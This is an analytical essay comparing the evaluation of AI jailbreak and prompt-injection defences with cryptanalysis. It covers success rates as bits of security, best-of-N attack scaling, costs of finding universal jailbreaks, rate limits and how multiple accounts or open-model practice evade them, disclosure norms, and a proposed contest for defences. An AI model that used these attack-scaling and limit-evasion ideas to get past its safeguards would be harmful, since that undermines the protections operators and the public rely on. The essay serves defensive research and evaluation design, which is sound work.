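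In his later talk to alignment researchers, Carlini warned them not to repeat his field's mistakes. Researchers in his field had written more than 9,000 papers on attacks that fool classifiers but made very limited progress. He described a defence published at a leading security conference. When he changed one character in its designers' own test program, the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 92% to 5%. He advised the alignment researchers to avoid any problem that would also require solving these attacks.

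Rando and colleagues, including Carlini, also recommend formal, limited problems for scientific work, as does *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). One objection is that real attackers do not keep to limited problems. Rando and colleagues accept that loosely defined attacks are worth demonstrating when the danger is clear, but they doubt that researchers who can't solve the limited problems will solve the broader ones.

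Carlini also said he could tell within two days whether a defence for image classifiers worked, but he thought nobody could do this for language models. AI agents have since made it much easier to search for attacks on language models. The agents still need a score to judge which attempts are working, and for harmful answers that score usually comes from another fallible model.

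## Can the strength of an AI defence be stated as a security level?

A cipher's security level expresses, in bits, how much computation the best known attack on it requires. In his 2019 talk, Carlini put defences for machine learning on a similar scale. He credited the comparison to David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia who gave the talk *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (2018).

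| Field | Chance that an attack succeeds | Chance at which a defence counts as broken |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2^-128 | 2^-127 |
| System security | 2^-32 (one in 4 billion) | 2^-20 (one in a million) |
| Machine learning | 2^-1 (one in two) | 2^0 (certainty) |

The last row refers to image classifiers. It fits the best defence in the 2018 re-test by Athalye and colleagues, which mislabelled 53% of attacked pictures.

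The gap between machine learning and the other two fields is enormous, even though the rows do not measure quite the same thing. A single guess has a 2^-128 chance of finding a 128-bit key, and every further guess raises the attacker's chance. The figure of one half for classifiers already includes as much searching as the attacker chooses to do. Cryptographers can also be more lenient than the last column suggests, since eSTREAM kept Grain v1 after an attack had reduced its security by one bit.

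Attacks on the best language models now succeed less than half the time. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports four types of automated attack on two Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests. The most successful attack on each model worked for 11.5% of requests on Opus 4.8 and 6.1% on Fable 5. On Carlini's scale, these rates are about 2^-3 and 2^-4.

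### From a success rate to a price

Suppose a defence stops 99.9% of attempts, attempts are independent, and each costs one cent. One attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and 1,000 is about 2^10, so the defence offers about 10 bits of security. On average, an attacker needs 1,000 attempts and spends $10.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

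If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 50% after 693 attempts and 99% after about 4,600. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to show that a 1% chance per attempt becomes roughly 60% after 90 attempts.

To raise the attacker's expected cost to $10 million, the defence would have to stop all but one attempt in a billion, which is about 30 bits of security. Nobody could confirm that rate by sampling. When n attempts all fail, testers can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 3/n, so they would need three billion failures in a row, at a cost of $30 million. Cryptographers can often avoid this problem by calculating how much computation an attack would take from its description, even if nobody could run it.

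### How success grows with more attempts

The 10-bit figure assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but attacks succeed much more often on some requests than on others. Suppose the attack works one time in ten on 1% of requests and never works on the rest. The defence still stops 99.9% of attempts overall. After 1,000 attempts at each request, the attacker has broken 1% of them, compared with 63% if all were equally hard. But an attacker who wants an answer to one of the easy requests needs only ten tries on average, which cost ten cents. The 10-bit figure therefore overstates the protection on the easy requests and understates it on the rest.

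Evans found that one attack on a classifier of small photographs took 82 steps on average, but only 3.6 on the 20 easiest pictures. An attacker who doesn't mind which picture the classifier gets wrong can therefore succeed in far fewer steps than the average.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used such differences to predict an attack's success rate after many attempts. In one test, an attack that randomly changes letters and capitals succeeded on 93% of 159 harmful requests to GPT-4.1-mini within 1,000 attempts each. A simple forecast based on 100 attempts per request gave only 77%, because it treated any request that had survived 100 attempts as unbreakable, even though the attack would succeed on some of these one time in 500. Feng and colleagues fitted a curve to the spread of success rates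 across requests and predicted 89%.

In their model, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts eventually shrinks in proportion to N^-α. The exponent α is small if many requests are very hard to break. With an α of 0.5, for example, an attacker needs four times as many attempts to halve the unbroken share.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) made up to 10,000 attempts per request on small open models and found that no fixed α fits. At two attempts, α was about 0.1, so doubling the attempts would reduce the share of unbroken requests by only 7%. Between 100 and 1,000 attempts, α rose above 2, so doubling the attempts would reduce that share by more than three quarters. A forecast with a fixed α will therefore make a model look safer than it is against an attacker who makes many attempts.

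Biroli's curve, fitted to 100 variations of each request, predicted the share of requests still unbroken after 10,000 variations to within about 25%. Predictions using a fixed exponent were off by a factor of up to 20. Biroli's method could help testers with small budgets, but Biroli tried it on only two models and had to collect 300 responses to each variation.

The choice of judging model affects the estimated security level about as much as the choice of curve. On the same responses, one model flagged 4.4% as harmful and another flagged 0.3%, a difference of nearly four bits. When people checked a sample without knowing the models' verdicts, they agreed with 14% of the first model's flags and 79% of the second's.

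Nguyen and colleagues show that a single attempt can be misleading. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, without a jailbreak. None succeeded on the first attempt. After 100 attempts at each request, a judge that only looks for stock phrases of refusal counted all 50 as successes, and a stricter judge counted 25. Some of the responses that passed were incoherent or off the subject, and judging 100 responses to each request gives more chances for a mistake than judging one.

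Rankings can also change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues found that the letter-changing attack did worse than a rival on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. Biroli's model implies that the same can happen to defences. An AI system that protects some requests weakly and others very strongly will look worse after a few attempts than one that protects all requests evenly, but better after a great many. No single number of bits could rank the two correctly for every attacker.

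These studies also leave out attackers who learn from failed attempts. An attacker learns almost nothing about the right key by trying a wrong one, but can use an AI's refusal to work out how to reword the next request.

### What ciphers have and AI defences lack

A full statement of a cipher's security gives an attacker's probability of success for a stated amount of data and work. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (2013) discusses one for AES, under which an attacker who has seen 2^50 outputs and performed 2^100 bit operations can distinguish the cipher from an ideal one with a probability of at most 2^-21. AI developers cannot yet make such a statement about a filter.

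One obstacle is that AI defences have no equivalent of brute force. A cipher's number of keys stays the same whatever new ideas cryptanalysts have, so trying every key gives each new attack a fixed standard to beat. For an AI filter, nobody knows what share of all possible prompts would get past it. The nearest substitute for brute force is to try random combinations of known techniques. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 techniques for the research organisation FAR.AI, enough for more than 100 million combinations. But this baseline depends on which techniques the testers collect, and a single new one could lower it.

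AI defences also have no key to lengthen. A cipher's designer can double the work of brute force by adding one bit to the key, with almost no effect on users. An AI developer who wants one more bit of security has to halve the attacker's success rate, which often makes the system less useful. In the 2025 re-test of 12 defences, for example, PIGuard added just under two bits of security but roughly halved the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

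Adding layers is a more promising way to gain bits. If a second filter independently stopped 99.9% of the attacks that passed the first, the two together would offer 20 bits. But attackers will look for inputs that pass both, so the real total is likely to be lower.

Attacks on reduced-round versions of a cipher show its safety margin because extra rounds normally make it harder to break. Extra training does not reliably make a model harder to break. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, attacked the open model Tulu 3 after each stage of the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Within ten attempts, a set of standard jailbreak templates succeeded on 50% of requests after the first stage, 67% after the second and 90% after the third. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) also reports only a weak correlation between models' scores on capability tests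 and their resistance to jailbreaks. A tester who breaks a smaller or less trained version of a model therefore learns little about the full version's safety margin.

### Hours, dollars and operations

Cryptographers disagree about how to count the work an attack takes, but they share a basic unit, the work of testing one key. Testers of AI defences use several different units, and nobody can convert one into another.

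The UK AI Security Institute, where Davies works, has found a way past every system it tested. It measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. That time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the government's announcement of the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). The increase was roughly 40 times, or just over five bits. Davies gives the times as ten minutes and seven hours, six months apart. He adds that jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours to find, while those for other harmful content took ten minutes, so a company's defences can be strong in one area and weak in another.

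Expert hours are easy to understand and, unlike the other units, reflect human ingenuity. But they depend on which experts do the work and what tools they have. A better attacking program could cut seven hours to one without any change in the defence.

Timm and colleagues estimate a price in dollars instead. In July 2026 they tested four companies' flagship models with requests about weapons and cyberattacks. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one subject. Their estimate is roughly

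price per query × candidate jailbreaks tried × queries per candidate,

with a correction for candidates that are near copies of each other.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 in each subject |
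| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 in each subject |

These figures are useful for comparing models, because details of the method can't explain a gap of more than 50 times between Grok and Fable. They are less reliable as estimates of what an attacker would pay. The expert's candidates worked on Grok 77% of the time and random ones only 6%, so a skilled attacker would pay far less. Skipping the quick first check that discards weak candidates would increase the cost, raising the estimate for chemical weapons on Grok from $102 to $719.

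The figure of $14,200 mostly reflects how much testing Timm and colleagues did. They derived it from the rule that n failures in a row put the success rate below about 3/n, so ten times as many failed candidates would have raised the figure tenfold. They also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* cites OpenAI's account of pre-launch testing, in which the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, some within hours. OpenAI says it blocked those particular attacks before release. The two results are compatible, but a buyer who saw only the FAR.AI table would probably be too confident in the defence.

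Ehghaghi and colleagues propose counting arithmetic operations, a unit closer to the one cryptographers use. Against a mid-sized version of the open model Qwen2.5, an attack that calculates gradients needed about 400 trillion operations per request to reach a 50% success rate, while the jailbreak templates needed 23 trillion. A count of attempts would have hidden this difference, because one step of the gradient attack takes far more computation than one template. But a larger model performs more operations for every word, so it will seem more secure by this measure even if it refuses no more often. The operation count also leaves out the work of the people who invented the templates.

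All these units differ from a cipher's security level in a more basic way. A level of 128 bits measures the work needed to carry out the best known attack against one key, and the attacker has to repeat that work for the next key. The hours or dollars needed to reach a universal jailbreak measure the effort of finding an attack. Until the company blocks the jailbreak, whoever found it can reuse it for a few cents or publish it.

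### Limiting the number of tries

The best argument for weak defences is that attackers may get only a few tries. A four-digit bank PIN has 10,000 possible values, or about 13 bits, which a computer could try in an instant. It works because the cash machine keeps the card after three wrong guesses, so a thief has a 0.03% chance of guessing the PIN. With the same limit, an attacker would beat the 10-bit defence in the earlier example only 0.3% of the time.

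AI companies can copy the bank by banning accounts that keep making suspicious requests and by fixing weaknesses quickly. If a company blocks each universal jailbreak within a day, an attacker who always needs a working one has to find a new one every day. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the company had strengthened its protections against "repeated misuse", among other problems. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that making a model robust is expensive and lowers its accuracy, and that other design choices may remove the risk. Ehghaghi and colleagues think a defender should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, without expecting to stop them all.

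This is a strong argument, and it means that a success rate per attempt is of little use for judging a product without knowing how many attempts its maker allows. But a cash machine can check with certainty whether a PIN is wrong, while an AI company has to guess which requests are attacks. Suppose its filter wrongly flags one harmless question in 1,000. Someone who asks 20 questions a day would collect three flags in about five months, so a strict three-strikes rule would ban many honest users. In *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini described a defence that spots a suspicious series of queries and confronts the attacker, then said he did not believe it worked.

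Limits on the number of attempts don't protect models whose weights are public. The attacker runs a private copy, so nobody counts the attempts, closes the account or repairs the model. Davies reports that, even without counting this advantage, such models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

Attackers can also practise on a public model and use only the finished attack on a closed one. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested this by preparing attacks on one open model and using them on another, where the attacks succeeded on 15% of requests within ten queries. That rate is modest, but the second model's owner cannot see the practice runs. In September 2026 CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* described jailbreaks found by researchers on small open models that "transferred straight to frontier systems".

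An attacker can get around the limit more directly by using many accounts. With 1,000 accounts and three tries on each, an attacker facing the 10-bit defence has a 95% chance of at least one success. A thief with many stolen bank cards can do something similar, but each PIN the thief guesses opens only one account, whereas a universal jailbreak found on one account works on all the others. Prompt injection may not require repeated tries. If an attacker sends the same planted instruction to a million people's email assistants and the defence stops it in 99.9% of cases, 1,000 people are still affected.

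Finally, some harms are so serious that even one successful attack is unacceptable. A bank can refund the few customers whose PINs thieves guess, but an AI company can't take back instructions for a weapon. Governments may not tolerate a single failure either. According to F5 (2026), a security company, the US Commerce Department suspended all access to Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 because of a jailbreak, though it later lifted the ban. A month later, Fable 5 was one of the two models on which Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak.

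## Can attacks on AI defences be published as cryptanalysis is?

eSTREAM's cryptanalysts published their attacks in full, and this put almost nobody at risk. When Hell and Johansson showed how to break F-FCSR-H on a desktop PC, the cipher had been in the portfolio for only a few months and presumably protected very little real traffic. The attack depended on how one family of ciphers handles its carries, so users of other ciphers had nothing to fear.

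Publication also helped later researchers. Grain's designers learned which part to change from two published attacks on its first version. Van Gent and Pulles described the kind of symmetry that would weaken HAWK before anyone had found one, and Claude Mythos Preview found one after what Anthropic calls an extensive review of the literature. Publication also helped researchers catch mistakes quickly. The false claim of a much faster attack on HAWK lasted only ten days because its proponents had described their method and Saarinen could program it.

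Attacks on a system are most useful before people depend on it. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks AI became good at cryptanalysis at the best possible time, because the world is still choosing its post-quantum algorithms. AI defences, however, often protect products that millions of people already use.

### Why a published jailbreak can do more harm

A criminal would have needed a program, some skill and 13 megabytes of known keystream to use the attack on F-FCSR-H. But anyone who can copy and paste can use a universal jailbreak, which works until the model's developer blocks it and may also work on other developers' models.

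The model's answers can also be dangerous. A researcher who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon has both the prompt that worked and the instructions it produced. The prompt loses most of its value to criminals once the company blocks it, but the instructions stay dangerous permanently. Disclosure rules therefore need to treat the two separately.

### The terms for attackers

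Companies that pay for attacks on their biology safeguards usually want to keep both the attacks and the safeguards secret. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get the model to answer five forbidden questions without alerting its moderation system. OpenAI vets the participants, and a non-disclosure agreement covers all their prompts, the model's answers, and any findings and communications. OpenAI used the same non-disclosure wording in its *Bio bug bounty* (2025) in July 2025 and its *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) a month later. According to its *Bio bug bounty* (2026), OpenAI has since doubled the reward to $50,000 and limited the programme to GPT-5.6 from late July.

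Secrecy about prompts and answers is easy to defend, but "findings" is much broader. Read literally, it stops a participant from telling anyone that the safeguards failed, or how long they took to beat. It also covers failed attempts, so outsiders cannot tell whether a defence has survived many skilled attackers or only a few. The lack of results against F-FCSR-H was hard to interpret for the same reason.

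Public arenas are less strict. In its 2025 contest, Gray Swan required participants to keep successful attacks private until early May, 30 days after the event. The models were anonymous, so a participant who then published an attack could not say whose model it had worked against. Gray Swan promised not to train its own defences on the attacks, but told participants that they were helping the AI companies secure their models. Sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. SaTML's organisers could be more open because the secrets in their contest were random strings, and they released the contest's conversations as a dataset.

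Companies publish some unflattering results. Anthropic reported that participants had beaten its public test in 2025, and OpenAI disclosed the universal jailbreaks found in GPT-5.6 Sol before its launch. But these are summaries, and the company decides what goes into them. The company has a strong reason to keep quiet, since a known jailbreak can lead a government to suspend a model, as happened to Claude Fable 5.

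### Secrecy and Kerckhoffs's principle

The case for secrecy is that most people who would misuse a jailbreak could not have found it themselves. Withholding an attack gives the company time to repair its defence before publication makes the attack available to everybody at once. This argument is strongest for biological weapons, where one success could be a catastrophe.

Kerckhoffs's principle indirectly supports publishing attacks, although it is a rule for designers and doesn't tell anyone to publish them. If a filter works only while a particular paragraph of text stays unpublished, the filter's security depends on keeping that paragraph secret. The paragraph is a poor substitute for a key, because the company did not choose it and cannot know who else has it.

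Other people may find the same attack, as happened with SIKE and SpoC. Suppose a hostile group has a 10% chance of discovering a given jailbreak in any month (an invented figure). The jailbreak then has a 90% chance of staying secret from the group for a month, but only a 28% chance of staying secret for a year. A short delay in publication therefore keeps most of the benefit of secrecy, but that benefit shrinks as the delay gets longer.

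Secrecy does the most harm by preventing independent checking. Most of what outsiders know about the failure of AI defences comes from published re-tests, such as the one of 12 defences by Nasr and colleagues. If only attackers who had signed non-disclosure agreements could have tested those defences, readers might still believe the near-zero attack success rates that most of the designers reported.

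### The dispute over cryptography in December 2026

Cryptographers now face the same choice. In July 2026 Anthropic published attacks that threatened no working system, after notifying HAWK's designers, the US government and industry. It also asked how researchers should respond if a model found an attack with immediate real-world effects.

A less comfortable case came within months, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that each company's researchers had independently discovered flaws in encryption methods that the internet relies on. The flaws are mathematical, so correcting a program will not remove them. The companies had reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They also said that NIST's post-quantum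 standards were unaffected and that the public faced no immediate threat.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, according to a Reuters report in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic had been waiting since October. The agency was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and to see any significant findings first. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) was less sure that every company had stopped, and the joint statement does not mention a pause.

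VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". Secrecy about the method is reasonable because replacing encryption is slow. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which are hurrying, do not expect to finish replacing it in their own systems until the first half of 2027.

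Secrecy about which algorithms were affected was harder to justify, and it caused trouble within days. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes how the lack of information led to increasingly dire speculation. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian collected some of the better guesses in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026). Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said it had received a briefing and advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, both widely used in web encryption, were affected. Schneier had heard from a source he trusted that one widely used elliptic curve was broken, but warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people. Without a published security level, nobody outside could tell whether it meant a practical attack or the loss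 of a few bits of security.

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms that the NSA's guidance flagged that the secret might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Whether or not he is right, his reasoning shows that under partial disclosure, advice specific enough for users to follow can also help attackers work out where to look.

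Soghoian fears that panic will lead to a rushed replacement of encryption, which would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems down. Knodel (2026), however, argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, and that a mathematical breakthrough does not necessarily break a cipher in use. Her example is a separate set of Anthropic results, on lattices, which the company shared privately in November and published at the end of that month. By 4 December outside cryptographers had judged them interesting but no threat to encryption in use. The case shows how quickly experts can calm people down when they have results to read. But Anthropic could publish these results because they were fairly harmless, so the case doesn't prove that it should have published the others.

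Shafi Goldwasser, who helped write the first modern definition of secure encryption, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that responsible disclosure is essential when a discovery threatens deployed systems, because people need time to assess it and respond. But she opposes slowing the research itself, since nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field.

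The reported pause supports her argument. One of Reuters's sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to it, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If so, the company gave up almost two thirds of that lead in this one area. The weaknesses remained while the people best placed to study them had stopped work.

Her distinction fits AI defences well. A company can ask attackers to delay publication without discouraging them from attacking. Restricting publication is harder to separate from restricting attacks when the attackers rely on AI. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards will hinder criminals, but they may also hinder honest analysts, as similar ones hindered Fluri and colleagues.

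### Testing on harmless targets

Organisers could recreate eSTREAM's safest condition by testing defences on a research model that nobody will deploy. Amazon did something like this when it built a new model for its 2025 tournaments. But a research model must resemble real products for the results to mean much, and the closer the resemblance, the more likely a published attack is to work on those products too.

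Cryptanalysts can reduce the risk of publishing an attack by demonstrating it on a weakened version of the scheme. Mythos cut the expected work of breaking HAWK-256, the small version meant for practice, from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Anyone with a large server could run the attack, but the full-sized versions stayed out of reach. In AI, the difference in security between small and large versions is much less dependable, so organisers could not promise that an attack on a small model would fail on a large one.

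Entrants could guard a harmless stand-in for the forbidden subject, such as a planted password or facts about an invented chemical, so that researchers could publish every answer the model gave. The prompts might still be dangerous, because a method that extracts an invented recipe could extract a real one. Stand-ins can also mislead, since a model that agrees to a harmless but forbidden action may still refuse a serious one.

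### Sealed evidence

An attacker can sometimes prove that an attack works without revealing it. Suppose someone claims to have broken a signature scheme. A sceptic creates a new key pair, publishes the public key and picks a message for the attacker to sign. If the attacker returns a valid signature, anyone can check it, and it reveals almost nothing about the method.

A planted secret allows much the same test for an AI defence. Before the contest, the organisers publish a hash of the secret, a short fingerprint that anyone can calculate from the secret but nobody can feasibly reverse. An attacker who extracts the secret announces it, and anyone can check that it matches the hash. SaTML's six-character secrets would be too short for this, because a computer trying a million strings a second could test all of the roughly 57 billion possibilities in under 16 hours. A random 128-bit string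 would be safe.

Harmful answers have no such check, so somebody has to read them. The attacker could give the prompt to a trusted referee, who would run it on a frozen copy of the system and announce only whether it worked, on which version and after how many attempts. The attacker could also publish a hash of the prompt with some random characters added, so that nobody could use the hash to confirm a guess at the prompt. If the prompt became public years later, the hash would prove that the attacker had it when the hash was published.

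Some attacks would be harder for a referee to check than others. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Green points out that anyone can run a complete attack, but subtle improvements like the one on AES often need human experts to check them. Jailbreaks fall in between, because running a prompt is easy but reviewers may disagree about whether the answer is harmful. If only one referee sees the answers, outsiders can't find out whether experts would disagree. It would be much better to have two or more referees judge the answers separately and publish how often they agree.

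They would also need to be independent. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the top models, but the NSA also breaks codes, so it has an interest in keeping some weaknesses secret. Soghoian argues that people from outside the intelligence agencies should take part in such decisions. AI companies have a similar conflict of interest when they referee attacks on their own products. The British and American government institutes that judged appeals in Gray Swan's contest are more plausible candidates.

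### Publication after repair

The most useful compromise for closed models is to publish an attack after the company has had time to fix the weakness. Old attacks on these models seem to become much less effective, since those from an earlier public contest hardly ever work on the most resistant recent models. Publishing old attacks would give criminals little that still works and let other researchers study why they had worked.

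A company may block one prompt without fixing the weakness behind it, so a referee should try variations before anyone calls the defence repaired. Attacks should also have a publication deadline, since otherwise a company could keep one secret forever by never finishing the repair. Gray Swan's 30-day deadline ran from the end of the contest, whether or not the weaknesses had been fixed. This gives companies a good reason to hurry, but 30 days may be too short when a weakness is hard to fix. The model's answers about weapons should stay secret even after the deadline.

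None of this works for models whose weights are public, because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. A researcher who finds a dangerous jailbreak for such a model could still have a referee confirm it and announce that the defence has failed, which would warn users without giving them the prompt.

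## How would an eSTREAM for AI defences be run?

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to test AI defences in a contest modelled on a cipher competition. A few plans include some of the parts such a contest would need, and the oldest comes closest.

### Existing proposals

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest with no closing date for programs that tell pictures of birds from pictures of bicycles. A program could decline to answer, but a single confident mistake on a clear picture would count as a break. Attackers could read all the code, as eSTREAM's cryptanalysts could.

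To enter, a program would have to label at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures correctly and resist every attack already submitted. Every few weeks, a review board would choose the most promising programs and offer a small prize for breaking each one, a stronger version of eSTREAM's focus status. The first program to survive for 90 days after being chosen would win half the prize money. Board members could not win prizes and would have to stay out of discussions about their recent co-authors' entries.

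The contest never seems to have started. The organisers first held a warm-up with three fixed attacks, and no entry scored 100% against all three until December 2019, 15 months later. The project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, still says the organisers are checking that result and preparing the launch.

The largest current plan comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) sets aside about £10 million over three years for an arena in which AI agents deal with one another while attackers try to make them break their security rules. Agents are scored separately for usefulness and security. The tentative prizes are £250,000 a quarter and £1 million a season. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, the arena will open in early 2027, with agents that run small businesses and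 sell real products. It will test whole agents, so a high score might reflect a better model as much as a better defence. ARIA plans to publish quarterly rankings, but not a list of recommended defences.

IFP's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* proposes a $250 million pilot to look for hidden triggers in AI models. The pilot would be based on a 1997 US military exercise. A new government office would select most of the teams, so the pilot would not be an open contest.

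### Rules for an AI version

The design below is a construction. No organisation has proposed it, and its figures are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

| Part | eSTREAM | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles | Software, restricted hardware | Prompt injection against an agent, retraining of an open model |
| Entry | Specification and code | Frozen code, model weights and training method, all public |
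| Standard to beat | AES | A strict set of rules outside the model |
| Break | Less work than the stated security level | A set success rate in new tests, within a set budget |
| Length | 41 months from call to portfolio | 14 months |
| Focus candidates | Extra publicity | Larger prizes for attackers |
| Repairs | Several for some ciphers | One |
| Result | Unranked portfolio | Unranked list with expiry dates |

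In the first profile, an agent does office tasks with tools such as email and a calendar. The attacker wins a scenario if planted text makes the agent take a specific action unrelated to its task. Kurakin and colleagues use a program to check that the agent used the right tool and that every number and nearly all the text match.

The second profile concerns open models. Organisers write 2,000 facts about an invented chemical and train a small model on them. Entrants then try to make the model forget the facts permanently. Attackers receive the altered model and half the facts, and may retrain it with a fixed amount of computation. They win if the model then correctly answers at least 140 of 400 four-option questions about the other half. A model that guesses at random would average 100 correct answers and reach 140 less than once in 100,000 tests.

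Because the facts are invented, organisers can also train a copy of the model that never saw them. They retrain this copy in the same way, and if it also reaches 140, the attackers' result is no evidence about whether the defence works. Nobody can reliably build this ideal comparison for real knowledge about weapons. However, real chemistry appears in far more of a model's training data, so a method that removes invented facts might still fail to remove real ones.

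### Deciding when a defence is broken

In the first profile, a defence counts as broken if an attack program succeeds in at least 10 of 200 new scenarios and then does so again in another 200. In each scenario, the program can make up to 100 attempts and use up to $10 of computing.

Repeating the test guards against lucky passes. An attack with a true success rate of 2% has a 0.7% chance of reaching ten successes in a single test, but someone who submitted it 100 times would have about an even chance of reaching ten at least once. The chance that it reaches ten in both a test and the repeat is about 1 in 18,000. An attack with a true success rate of 8% passes both tests 93% of the time.

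Brown and colleagues would have counted a single mistake as a break. That rule suits a system that must never fail, but it can't separate strong defences from weak ones if every entry fails. Under a similar rule, attackers broke all 44 defences at SaTML in 2024.

The program that checks for success can also make mistakes. Kurakin and colleagues' program ignores the order of letters when it compares text, so it would count an anagram as a match. Jain, Hartmann and Li ran a contest in spring 2026 between 21 attack programs and 20 defences, all on the same open model. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), they warn that their automatic checks can miss a secret when it appears inside a refusal.

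Small error rates matter because attackers make so many attempts. If a checker wrongly reports a success once in 1,000 attempts, it will report false successes in about 19 of the 200 scenarios, nearly twice the number needed for a break. Organisers should therefore have people label a sample of attempts by hand and publish the checker's error rate. Even if they found no mistakes in 5,000 attempts, the true rate could be as high as 0.06%, which would produce false successes in about 12 scenarios. People should also read one claimed success from each scenario, at most 200 per test, before that scenario counts towards a break.

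### Usefulness and cost

Every eSTREAM cipher had to beat AES in some respect. For AI agents, the standard to beat could be a separate program like Progent, which checks each action against strict rules. Progent did well in its re-test. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences with an adaptive attack that needs few resources, and likewise found that some still gave protection, especially those built into the system around the model. But the agent completed only 60% as many tasks with Progent as without it. Entries would have to keep at least 70% of the undefended agent's usefulness, since anyone who will accept less can use the strict rules.

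The test of usefulness needs a mixture of tasks, because a defence that ignores all instructions in documents would do well if the user fully specified every task. In some *AutoDojo* tasks, the user specifies the whole action. In others, the agent has to find the details in a document, or the user tells it to do whatever the document asks.

An entry may at most double the computing the agent needs. Amazon set similar limits in its 2025 contest. Sahai and colleagues report that each assistant had to reply within 45 seconds, and that its helper models could have no more than 800 million parameters in total, a tenth the size of the main model.

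### Phases and attackers

Entrants have four months to build their defences, and attackers then try to break them in three phases of three months each. Designers may repair a defence once, in the month after phase 1. A second repair might save a good idea, but it would use up attackers' time, as the cipher ABC did in eSTREAM.

Bernstein records hundreds of evaluations of eSTREAM's 34 submissions, but nobody guaranteed that each cipher would receive a thorough attack. AI attackers make that guarantee affordable. If three of them attacked every entry on two different models, at $10 a scenario, the attacks would cost at most $12,000 per entry in each phase, or $480,000 for 40 entries in phase 1. Repeat tests would add a little more.

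Organisers need several AI attackers because each one misses some successful attacks. In a separate experiment by Jain and colleagues, three attacking models together found about twice as many different successful inputs as the best one alone, though at three times the cost. Attackers also need a record of their earlier attempts and the responses to them. In another test, an attacker with this record won 13 of 36 contests, while one without it won none.

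Each break wins a prize of $5,000, or $20,000 if the target is a focus candidate. Entrants may attack their rivals' defences. Because the planted actions are harmless, organisers can usually publish attacks at the end of each phase. If an attack also works on real products, they can withhold its text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a contest whose organisers withheld most of the attack texts from the public but shared the full data with the British and American government institutes.

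Organisers also publish the number of failed attacks on each defence and the resources they used, so that a lack of breaks is easier to interpret than it was for F-FCSR-H.

### The final list

Babbage and colleagues promised to update eSTREAM's portfolio "as circumstances dictate" but did not define those circumstances. An AI contest should state them in advance, because attackers' tools improve so quickly. The list gives the models on which each defence survived, the best attack against it and the date of the last test. A defence comes off the list if:

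- anyone breaks it under the contest's rules, using whatever tools exist at the time;
- twelve months pass without a new test;
- the developer withdraws the models on which it survived.

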